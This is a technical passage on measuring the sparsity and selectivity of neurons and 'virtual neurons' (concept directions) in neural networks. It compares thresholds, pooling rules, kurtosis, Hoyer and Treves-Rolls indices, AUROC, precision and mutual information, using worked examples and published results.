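The researcher has to choose the threshold for a raw projection, and the choice can greatly change the measured sparsity. Suppose a concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs. Its projections are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 when the concept is absent and on 4 when it is present.

| Threshold | Active without the concept | Active with the concept | Active overall |
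|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% | about 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 98% | about 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% | about 1.0% |

The direction and the data are the same in every row, but the unit looks dense in the first row and very sparse in the last. At a threshold of 2, about 70 per cent of the active inputs lack the concept, because inputs without it are 99 times as common as inputs with it. At a threshold of 3, the unit is active about as often as the concept is present, but it misses 16 per cent of the inputs with the concept and is active on nearly as many inputs without it.

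Researchers commonly use one of four rules.

| Rule | Threshold here | Active overall | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% | Needs no labels, and suits units with a trained offset | Arbitrary for a raw projection |
| Midpoint of the class means | 2 | 3.2% | Needs only two averages | Too low for a rare concept |
| High percentile of concept-free inputs, here the 99.9th | 3.09 | 0.9% | Fixes the false-alarm rate, whatever the shape of the distribution | Needs many concept-free inputs |
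| Learned offset, here the one with fewest errors | 3.15 | 0.9% | Fits the data and the purpose | Depends on the mix of inputs and on what the fit rewards |

The midpoint gives the fewest errors when the two groups are equally common and have the same normal spread. For a rarer concept, the best threshold is higher. In this example it is 2 + ln(99)/4, or about 3.15, and using the midpoint instead produces roughly eight times as many errors. Learning the offset from a balanced training set gives a threshold near 2, which is too low for natural data.

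Setting the threshold at a percentile can partly determine the measured sparsity in advance. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CATS, a method that speeds up language models by setting small SiLU activations to zero. It takes a target sparsity and uses the matching percentile of the activations as its cut-off. This is sensible for saving computation, but a unit thresholded at its own 90th percentile is active on 10 per cent of inputs by construction. Taking the percentile from concept-free inputs helps only a little when the concept is rare. With the 98th percentile and a concept present in 1 per cent of inputs, the unit must be active on between 2 and 3 per cent of inputs, however good the direction is. It is therefore better to report sparsity at several thresholds.

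### Pooling over tokens and image positions

A transformer produces one activation vector per token, which may be a piece of text or a patch of an image, and a convolutional network produces one per image position. If the labels describe whole texts or images, the researcher has to pool these into one value per text or image. Klindt and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions before projecting. Averaging after projecting would give the same result, but if a ReLU is applied to the projection, it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the ReLU. If four tokens have projections of −3, −3, −3 and 5, averaging first gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Applying the ReLU first gives an average of 1.25, and taking the highest value instead of the average gives 5.

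Goldberg and colleagues studied how concept activations are distributed across tokens. They used an image model, a text model and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which handles both, with datasets that mark where each concept occurs. Their concept directions included averages of activation vectors, linear classifiers and SAE latents. They took background tokens only from inputs without the concept, because attention can carry information about a concept to neighbouring tokens.

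On a set of labelled images, the background projections were roughly normal and centred on zero. Even at the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the tokens inside a concept's region exceeded the 98th percentile of the background. The rest were hard to tell from tokens in images without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. The labels may cause some of the overlap, especially in text, where a passage labelled joyful contains many words that express no joy on their own.

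If a few tokens carry most of the signal, the highest projection should detect a concept better than the average projection. Goldberg and colleagues compared several pooling rules, choosing the layer and threshold for each concept on separate validation data. The table gives each rule's F1 score for Llama with classifier directions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The summary token is a special position meant to represent the whole input, and "asking the model" means putting the question in a prompt.

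| Dataset | Last token | Average | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

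Using the highest-scoring token beats the next best method by 6 to 14 points on every dataset. This doesn't prove that the useful signal is confined to a few tokens, so Goldberg and colleagues kept the rule and varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of in-concept tokens exceeded the threshold, because lower thresholds let in too much background. SAE latents were an exception. They performed similarly over a wide range of thresholds, probably because their training already suppresses weak activations.

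They trace the pattern to attention heads that read a concept's direction and write back along it. In their mathematical model, such heads widen the gaps between tokens that already have high projections faster than they widen other gaps. Disabling such heads in real models shrank the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why some tokens have higher projections to begin with.

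Using the highest token projection is therefore a good default for detecting whether a concept occurs anywhere in an input, but it needs its own threshold because longer inputs have more chances of a false alarm. In the 1 per cent example, a threshold of 3 catches only 0.13 per cent of concept-free tokens. If a text has 100 such tokens and their projections are independent, its highest one exceeds 3 about 13 per cent of the time and exceeds 2 about 90 per cent of the time. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the size of the effect will differ, but long inputs will still look more active than short ones. Sparsity figures for virtual neurons should therefore be labelled as counting either tokens or whole inputs.

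## Measuring sparsity

Researchers use "sparsity" for three different properties of neurons and virtual neurons. A direction can score high on one and low on another, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which property it measures.

### Three quantities with one name

Activations form a table with one row per input and one column per unit, where a unit is a neuron or a virtual neuron.

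| Quantity | Computed from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sparsity | One column: one unit, many inputs | How rarely or unevenly does this unit respond? |
| Population sparsity | One row: one input, many units | How few units respond to this input? |
| Weight sparsity, or axis alignment | The weights in w | How few neurons does the direction combine? |

Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* gives a medical example in which lifetime sparsity and weight sparsity differ. Most diseases are rare, but a single disease can cause many symptoms. In a layer with one neuron per symptom, a virtual neuron for such a disease would be active on few patients but have weights on many neurons. Increasing one kind of sparsity can also reduce the other. When Hoyer fitted NMF to photographs of faces with sparse writing directions, the components were local parts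 of a face. Making each component's strength sparse across the photographs instead produced whole faces, because each component had to account for more of any image in which it appeared.

Lifetime and population sparsity can also differ. Suppose one unit out of ten always has an activation of 10 and the other nine always have 0. Population sparsity is then as high as it can be on every input, but the active unit has no lifetime sparsity because it responds equally to everything. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports a milder difference in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. Average excess kurtosis, one of the measures defined below, was 3.50 for lifetime sparsity (each neuron across images) and 12.51 for population sparsity (each image across neurons).

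Population sparsity is defined over a set of units, so it can't be measured for a single virtual neuron. For a set of concepts, the score may reflect the method used to find them more than the network. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) compared ways of breaking image embeddings into concepts. K-means clustering assigns every image to exactly one cluster, so it got a perfect sparsity score of 1 by construction, but its image classification accuracy was 0.53. The paper's own method had a lower sparsity score, 0.38, and a higher accuracy, 0.74.

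### Four measures of lifetime sparsity

Most of these measures come from neuroscience. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* traces the interest in sparsity to Barlow's efficient coding hypothesis that the brain uses as few spikes as possible to transmit a signal. To test such ideas, neuroscientists needed to quantify how sparsely a neuron fires. In the formulas below, v₁ to vₙ are one unit's activations on n inputs.

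The active fraction is the simplest:

active fraction = (number of inputs with vᵢ > θ) / n

The active share depends on the threshold θ, as the previous section showed, and it ignores how far above the threshold an activation lies. Some papers report the inactive share instead. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports it for brain recordings, with a threshold of four spikes.

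The Treves-Rolls ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares:

a = (Σvᵢ/n)² / (Σvᵢ²/n)

If a unit's activation is always either 0 or some fixed value, a is exactly the active fraction. For graded activations, it is a kind of active fraction that gives strong responses more weight. According to *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, the ratio came out of Treves and Rolls's theoretical work on the capacity of neural networks, and Rolls and Tovee used it on the firing rates of single neurons. A low a means a sparse unit, which is awkward for a sparsity measure. Vinje and Gallant therefore used a reversed and rescaled version:

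S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The normalized sparsity (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n) is 0 when the unit responds equally to all n inputs and 1 when it responds to only one. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies it to both lifetime and population sparsity. Other papers leave out the division and report 1 − a, which has a maximum of 1 − 1/n. The difference is negligible with thousands of inputs, but with eight inputs the maximum is 0.875.

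The Hoyer index comes from signal processing:

H = (√n − Σ|vᵢ| / √(Σvᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The Hoyer measure, H, runs from 0, when all the values have the same size, to 1, when only one of them is non-zero. For non-negative activations, H = √n(1 − √a)/(√n − 1), where a is the Treves-Rolls ratio and n is the number of inputs. The two measures therefore rank such units' sparsity identically on a fixed set of inputs, so there is little point in reporting both.

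Excess kurtosis compares the activations with a Gaussian, or normal, distribution:

K = (1/n) Σ((vᵢ − v̄)/s)⁴ − 3

Here v̄ is the mean and s the standard deviation. A Gaussian has K = 0. A positive K means that rare, extreme values account for more of the variance than they would in a Gaussian.

These measures apply unchanged to artificial networks. For example, *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* reports 1 − a, the inactive share, and the kurtosis for deep-network units, based on their responses to 2,000 photographs.

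### What happens when the zero point moves

A raw projection can be negative, and its zero point is arbitrary. For example, if a list of ten activations contains nine zeros and a ten, adding 5 to every value or subtracting the mean doesn't change which input stands out, or by how much.

| Measure | Nine 0s and a 10 | Nine 5s and a 15 | Nine −1s and a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active fraction above 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
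| Treves-Rolls, rescaled (S) | 1 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Hoyer index | 1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Excess kurtosis | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Adding 5 to every value in the list takes the Treves-Rolls and Hoyer scores from the top of their range to near the bottom. Centring the list pushes the Treves-Rolls score above 1, which is meaningless because nothing can be sparser than a unit that responds to one input. The formula fails because positive and negative values cancel in the mean. A long list of Gaussian noise centred on zero would score almost 1, as if it were perfectly sparse.

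For some purposes, a sparsity measure should fall when a constant is added to every value. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists this among six properties that a good measure should have. The argument comes from economics. If everyone receives a trillion dollars, the old differences in wealth hardly matter. Of the fifteen measures compared, only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality, has all six properties. On the ten-value list, it falls from 0.9 to 0.15 when 5 is added to each value. But the argument assumes that zero is meaningful, as it is for money or the output of a ReLU. On a raw projection, the Gini index would depend on the researcher's choice of offset as well as on the direction.

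Taking absolute values partly fixes the problem. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses Willmore and Tolhurst's version of the Treves-Rolls measure, which takes absolute values so that it can handle negative responses. After the same rescaling, this version gives the centred list a score of 0.71 instead of 1.11. The new score is within the valid range, but it still depends on where zero lies, and the measure counts a strongly negative projection as activity.

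For signed projections, excess kurtosis is the best of the four measures because shifting or rescaling the values doesn't change it. The active fraction also works if the threshold moves with the values. The Treves-Rolls and Hoyer measures suit activations with a well-defined zero, such as those of ReLU neurons, SAE latents or a projection after an offset and a ReLU. They also suit the weights of a direction, where zero means a neuron doesn't contribute. A single neuron has a Hoyer index of 1, while the French direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has an index of 0.09.

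Kurtosis doesn't depend on whether the extreme values are above or below the mean, so a list of nine tens and a zero also scores 5.1, although that unit is nearly always active. Skewness, which averages the third power instead of the fourth, is 2.7 for the list with one ten and −2.7 for the list with one zero.

Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers. If a thousand Gaussian values are joined by one that lies 20 standard deviations out, perhaps because of a corrupted input, K jumps from 0 to about 80. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* uses a less sensitive index for sensory signals, based on the average distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. The index is −1 for a Gaussian and higher for a sparser signal. The same outlier would raise it only to about −0.87. Like kurtosis, it doesn't change when a constant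 is added to every value. If the two indices disagree about a direction, the few inputs with the largest projections are worth checking.

The opposite problem is that a small sample may contain too few extreme values. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, point out that a small set of images may miss rare, large responses, which makes the sparsity estimate too low. If a concept occurs in one input out of a thousand, a sample of 100 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example. The virtual neuron's responses would then look like background noise, even if it detects the concept well.

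### Common concepts look less sparse

A low sparsity score can mean that a direction is poor, or only that its concept is common. Take the earlier example in which projections have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 0 without the concept and on 4 with it. If a share p of the inputs has the concept and the two centres are d apart, the excess kurtosis is

K = d⁴p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (1 + d²p(1 − p))²

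The table keeps d at 4 and changes only the frequency of the concept.

| Inputs with the concept | Excess kurtosis | Active above 3 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 1.0% | 0.998 |
| 4% | 2.9 | 3.5% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 8.5% | 0.998 |
| 50% | −1.3 | 42% | 0.998 |

The direction detects the concept equally well in every row, so the active fraction rises only because the concept becomes more frequent. Kurtosis is harder to interpret, because it peaks when the concept is in about 4 per cent of inputs and falls on either side. When the concept is much rarer than that, its few examples hardly change the shape of the distribution, which stays close to the Gaussian background. When the concept is common, the distribution has two large groups and no rare extremes, so K is negative. K crosses zero when the concept is in about 21 per cent of inputs, where an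 excellent detector has the same kurtosis as Gaussian noise.

Dong and Hu's measurements on VGG probably include an example of this mismatch. They computed the kurtosis of each unit's responses to 50,000 photographs and found that it tended to rise through the last convolutional layers. In the final layer, which has one unit for each of 1,000 object classes, it was lower than in the other layers they examined. Dong and Hu read this as weak selectivity, but the network identifies the object in a photograph by comparing these units' values, so the units are unlikely to be bad at telling the classes apart. The low kurtosis more likely reflects how each unit's values are distributed over photographs of other classes.

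Sparsity is still informative when the concept's frequency is fixed. With the concept in 1 per cent of inputs, moving the centres from 2 to 4 standard deviations apart raises K from 0.14 to 1.8 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.998. It is therefore reasonable to use sparsity to compare directions for the same concept on the same inputs. A sparsity ranking of directions for different concepts depends on both the quality of the directions and how often the concepts occur, so it should include those frequencies.

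### Searching for directions that don't look Gaussian

Researchers can also use sparsity to find directions without labels. This works because a projection onto a random direction usually looks roughly Gaussian, as sums of many small contributions tend to. If the neurons are independent and have a variance of 1, and w has length 1, the kurtosis of the projection is

K(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴Kᵢ

where Kᵢ is the kurtosis of neuron i. Suppose a layer has 1,000 such neurons, each active on 1 per cent of inputs and always at the same strength. Each neuron has a kurtosis of 95. For random weights the sum of the fourth powers is about 0.003, so the projection has a kurtosis of only 0.28. Real neurons are correlated, and one outlier coordinate can dominate the sum, so the figure for a real layer may be well above this. Still, a direction whose projection is far from Gaussian is unusual enough to deserve a look.

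Projection pursuit, which Friedman and Tukey introduced in 1974, searches for such directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) also assumes that each activation vector is a mixture of independent sources, such as unrelated concepts. Mixtures look more Gaussian than their sources, so the least Gaussian projections should be the sources. FastICA, a common algorithm, can extract them one at a time.

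The search should target directions whose kurtosis is far from zero, whether positive or negative. In the three-neuron layer, French, legal language and questions each occur in half of the sentences. The projection onto the French direction has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, while each neuron has about −0.8. Searching for the highest kurtosis would lead away from all three concepts to an equal mixture of them, such as (1, 1, 1), which has a kurtosis of −0.67. Maximising kurtosis works well for finding rare concepts, but it can't find ones as common as these. A concept that occurs in about 21 per cent of sentences has a kurtosis near zero, so searching for either high or low kurtosis would miss it.

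### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

ROTATE, a method introduced in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), applies the same idea to a network's weights. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix U to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by U also gives one score per token. If the neuron concerns a single topic, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average, so the scores should have high kurtosis.

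This was tested on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. In Llama 2 7B, the median concept neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo 7B, the figure was 95 per cent. In another model that could be followed through training, the kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early on, so it isn't just a product of the architecture.

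Most neurons have several topics mixed together. To separate them, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length as w that minimises

−λ·log(1 + K(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, with λ setting how much it counts, and the cosine keeps v close to the original neuron. After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens with extreme scores so that the next search finds others. Without masking, repeated searches kept finding nearly the same direction. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches per weight vector and called the resulting directions vocabulary channels. One neuron in Gemma 2 2B, for example, had separate channels for riding and for platforms.

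A language model described each channel and wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed the test if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting sentences.

| Model and layer | ROTATE channels | Better of two SAE baselines | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
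| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The kurtosis search finds something real, but in Gemma more than half of the channels failed. The comparison with SAEs is also a little unfair, because those SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations, not to decompose a neuron's weights. FastICA did no better than chance when Avrahamy and colleagues ran it on the token embeddings most and least similar to a neuron's weights. The test covered only 40 neurons and doesn't show how well ICA would work on a layer's activations.

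The search also ran into the outlier problem, often converging on "glitch tokens", which the model barely saw in training and whose embeddings have extreme lengths. These tokens produce high kurtosis that doesn't reflect any meaning, so the team had to exclude them in advance. ROTATE also inherently misses directions that have little to do with particular tokens, such as those that track a word's position in the text.

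Vocabulary kurtosis measures how few tokens a direction concerns. It uses the same formula as lifetime sparsity, but its values come from fixed weights, with one value per token and no inputs involved, so it doesn't measure how often the direction is active. A channel for riding could have extreme scores for "ride" and "horse" and near-zero scores for other tokens, yet have a large projection on half of all inputs. Measuring its lifetime sparsity requires running text through the model, projecting the residual stream onto the channel and computing K over the inputs.

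## Measuring selectivity

A virtual neuron can be very sparse and still respond to the wrong inputs. Selectivity measures check for this by comparing its activations on inputs labeled as having the concept (positives) and inputs labeled as lacking it (negatives). In work on probes, "selectivity" can also mean a classifier's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones, which is a check against chance results.

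### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their class selectivity index from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the images of each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. For a single concept, the two averages are those with and without the concept.

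The range from 0 to 1 depends on activations never being negative. This held for the units that Morcos and colleagues studied, because a ReLU followed every layer except the output, but raw projections can be negative. Suppose a concept's projections average 2, all others average −1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to every projection. The last two columns give d′ (explained in the next part) and AUROC.

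| Constant added | Mean with concept | Mean without | Class index | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 12 | 9 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | undefined | 3 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 0.98 |

The unit separates the two groups equally well in every row, but the index can take almost any value. Applying a ReLU brings the index back into range, but it still depends on the offset. If the projections are normally distributed, a ReLU at the original zero gives an index of 0.92. Subtracting 1 from the projections before applying the ReLU raises the index to 0.98, although the unit then misses 16 per cent of the positives instead of 2 per cent.

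The index also does not account for how much activations vary within a class. A unit that is active on only one image in the dataset gets the maximum score of 1, because its average activation is zero for every other class. If that image's class has 1,000 members, the unit's AUROC for the class is 0.5005, barely above chance. A high index on a very sparse unit therefore needs a second measure alongside it.

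The name "class selectivity index" is also ambiguous. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) defines it as (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of top-activating images kept for a neuron, at most 100, and M is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the activation on those images. A neuron with N = 100 and M = 5 would score 0.96. The index of Morcos and colleagues could be far lower for the same neuron because it uses every image and measures preference for a single class.

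### d′ and AUROC

The standardised mean difference, d′, divides the gap between the two averages by the spread:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s, with s = √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Here μ₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives, and μ₀ and s₀ are those of the negatives. Adding a constant changes neither the difference between the means nor the standard deviations, and rescaling changes both by the same factor. d′ therefore stays the same in either case, so it can be used with signed projections.

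AUROC uses only the ranking. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive is higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. Below 0.5, the unit's activation tends to be lower when the concept is present. Reversing the sign of w turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

For two normal distributions with the same spread, either measure determines the other:

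AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is itself normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 when measured in units of s. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. A d′ of 1, 2, 3 or 4 therefore gives an AUROC of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 or 0.998. With s defined as above, the formula also holds for normal distributions with different spreads.

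The formula for converting d′ to AUROC fails for activations that are mostly zero. Suppose an SAE latent has an activation of 10 on half of the positives and 0 on everything else. Its d′ is 1.41, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.84, but its actual AUROC is 0.75 because the positives with zero activation tie with the negatives.

Two units with the same AUROC can also be useful for very different purposes. A unit with normal distributions and a d′ of 0.95 has an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the SAE latent. If the concept is in 1 per cent of inputs and the threshold lets through half of the positives, only 3 per cent of that unit's active inputs have the concept, whereas all of the SAE latent's active inputs do. The latent misses half of the inputs that have the concept, perhaps because the SAE has split the concept into pieces.

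AUROC is popular for comparing many units with many concepts because it needs no threshold. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to match neurons in two protein language models to concepts such as single amino acids and groups of similar ones. The paper computes the AUROC for every pair of neuron and concept, assigns each neuron to its best-scoring concept, and uses a cut-off of 0.75 in parts of the analysis. This cut-off is lenient. Suppose an amino acid makes up 5 per cent of a protein, and a neuron's activations are normally distributed with the same variance whether or not that amino acid is present. If the neuron's AUROC is 0.75, a threshold that catches half of the amino acid's occurrences will also flag many other positions, and about 87 per cent of all flagged positions will be false alarms.

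### Precision, recall and rare concepts

AUROC can flatter a virtual neuron for a rare concept because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. Precision does. At a given threshold, recall is the share of positives that are active, and precision is the share of active inputs that are positives:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of inputs with the concept, R is the recall and F is the share of negatives above the threshold. The next table uses the earlier example with distributions four standard deviations apart.

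| Inputs with the concept | AUROC | Precision at threshold 2 | Precision at threshold 3 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 98% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.998 | 30% | 86% | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 4% | 38% | 0.77 |

Recall is 98 per cent at a threshold of 2 and 84 per cent at 3, whatever the concept's frequency. In the 1 per cent row, most of the active inputs at a threshold of 2 are false alarms, despite a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998.

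Researchers often test on equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in the first row. This balanced set is fine for estimating R and F, but the precision measured on it doesn't apply to natural data. We can calculate the precision on natural data by putting the natural frequency of positives into the formula.

Average precision, the last column, covers all thresholds at once. Rank the inputs from highest to lowest activation, compute the precision at the position of each positive, and average:

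AP = (1/P) Σ i/rᵢ

P is the number of positives and rᵢ is the rank of the i-th positive from the top. With three positives at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. Like AUROC, average precision doesn't change when a constant is added to every activation. In a large dataset, a random ranking scores about p, so an average precision of 0.5 is about chance level for a concept present in half of the inputs, but excellent for a concept present in one input in a thousand.

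Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to find MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B and other language models that respond to descriptions of one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They ranked the statements of a personality questionnaire by each neuron's value before its activation function. Average precision depends only on the order of these values, so it works even when some are negative. The questionnaire has 60 statements, 12 for each trait, and with so few inputs a random ranking scores about 0.25 on average. Average precision is therefore hard to compare across datasets unless the researcher reports the number of positives and negatives.

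### The choice of negatives

"Selective for French" can mean that a unit separates French from all the other text in a dataset, or that it separates French from similar languages. Suppose the projections onto a "French" direction are normally distributed within each language, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 4 for French, 3.5 for Spanish, 1 for German and 0 for English.

| Negatives | AUROC for French |
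|---|---|
| English only | 0.998 |
| German only | 0.98 |
| Spanish only | 0.64 |
| 97% English, 2% German, 1% Spanish | 0.994 |
| Equal parts of the three | 0.87 |

The direction and the French texts are the same in every row. When the negatives come from several groups, the AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the negatives. A closely related group that is rare in the data therefore has almost no effect on the overall score. An AUROC of 0.994 here would support the claim that the unit separates French from most of the collection. But "French neuron" would be a bad label, because the unit responds to Spanish almost as strongly and may track Romance languages or something else that French and Spanish texts share.

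Precision shows the problem more clearly than AUROC. If French makes up 1 per cent of the collection, replacing the English-only negatives with the natural mixture lowers the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.994, but it lowers precision at a threshold of 3 from 86 to 49 per cent. Spanish accounts for about four-fifths of the false alarms, although it is only 1 per cent of the negatives.

The same thing can happen with amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues show a neuron that is strongly active on both isoleucine and valine, two similar amino acids that often replace each other in evolution. If a neuron responded equally to these two and to nothing else, and all 20 amino acids were equally common, its AUROC would be 0.97 for isoleucine against the rest but 0.5 for isoleucine against valine alone. Pomerants and colleagues reduce this risk by including groups of similar amino acids among their concepts.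 A group containing just these two would have an AUROC of 1 and become the neuron's label. Without such a group, the neuron would be wrongly labeled "isoleucine" or "valine".

Using only closely related concepts as negatives creates the opposite problem. Harada and Hamada compared statements about each of five personality traits with statements about the other four. A neuron with a high score for extraversion therefore distinguishes extraversion from the other traits, but it might respond just as strongly to a recipe or a weather report. This choice of negatives also affects their finding that the most selective neurons for different traits overlap much less than random sets would. A neuron that responds to both extraversion and agreeableness gets a lower score for each, because strong responses to one trait count as errors when the other is the target.

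Selectivity also depends on the negatives used to fit the direction. A direction fitted only on French and English may capture features that French shares with Spanish, and adding Spanish and German to the training negatives can make it more specific to French. Test results should still include a separate score for each negative group, because a pooled score can hide a failure on one of them.

### Mutual information

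Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation v reduces uncertainty about the label t:

I(v; t) = H(t) − H(t | v)

H(t) is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty in bits before we see the activation, and H(t | v) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A unit can provide at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no concept present in half of the inputs, but at most 0.08 bits about one present in 1 per cent of them, so it helps to divide by H(t) and report the share of the uncertainty removed.

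Mutual information doesn't change when the activations are shifted, rescaled or reversed, so it suits signed projections, but it doesn't show whether the unit's activation rises or falls with the concept. It can also detect a concept whose examples fall in the middle of the activation range, with examples without the concept on both sides. AUROC can miss this pattern completely.

Mutual information and the class index can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and one unit has an activation of 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 10, with almost no variation within a class. Its class index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33, but its activation identifies the class every time, so its mutual information with the class is 3.3 bits. Another unit is active on every member of one class and on nothing else. Its class index is 1, but its mutual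 information is only 0.47 bits because its activation is the same for the other nine classes.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their class index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales and shifts each unit's values, lowered the index in these networks but raised the mutual information. They conclude that batch normalisation encourages units with information about several classes. Their ablation tests, which switch units off, measure whether selective units matter to the network, which is a separate question.

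Mutual information is harder to estimate than AUROC. Researchers usually sort the activations into bins, and random differences between bins inflate the estimate. With 100 inputs, ten bins and two equally common classes, a unit unrelated to the class gets an estimate of about 0.065 bits on average. This bias shrinks with more data and grows with more bins.

### A separability score based on Jensen-Shannon distance

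In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the ordinary units of a language model and 18 per cent for the latents of an SAE. But a shared unit can still separate two concepts perfectly, since it could appear in both lists with activations near 10 for nouns and near 20 for verbs. The researchers therefore wanted a measure that uses the whole distribution of a unit's activations.

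Their separability score compares the distributions f₁ to f_k of one unit's activations for k concepts. If M is the equal-weight average of these distributions, then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. D is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if none of them overlap. A layer's score is the average of D over its units.

JSD equals the mutual information between activation and label when all k concepts are equally common. The score therefore doesn't depend on the activation's offset or scale, or on the natural frequency of the concepts. The square root makes low values look larger, so a unit with D = 0.34 provides only about 12 per cent of the information needed to identify the concept.

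Fereidouni and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B. They used coordinates of the residual stream as the ordinary units and took the SAEs from public collections. The five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities (such as people and places), news topics, emotions and encyclopedia topics (DBpedia). In the table, the number after each Gemma SAE's size is its average number of active latents per input, so a lower number means a sparser SAE.

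| Dataset and number of classes | Gemma, ordinary units | 16k SAE, 285 active | 16k SAE, 116 active | 65k SAE, 197 active | 65k SAE, 93 active | DeepSeek, ordinary units | DeepSeek SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 4 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| News, 4 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Emotions, 6 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
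| DBpedia, 14 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
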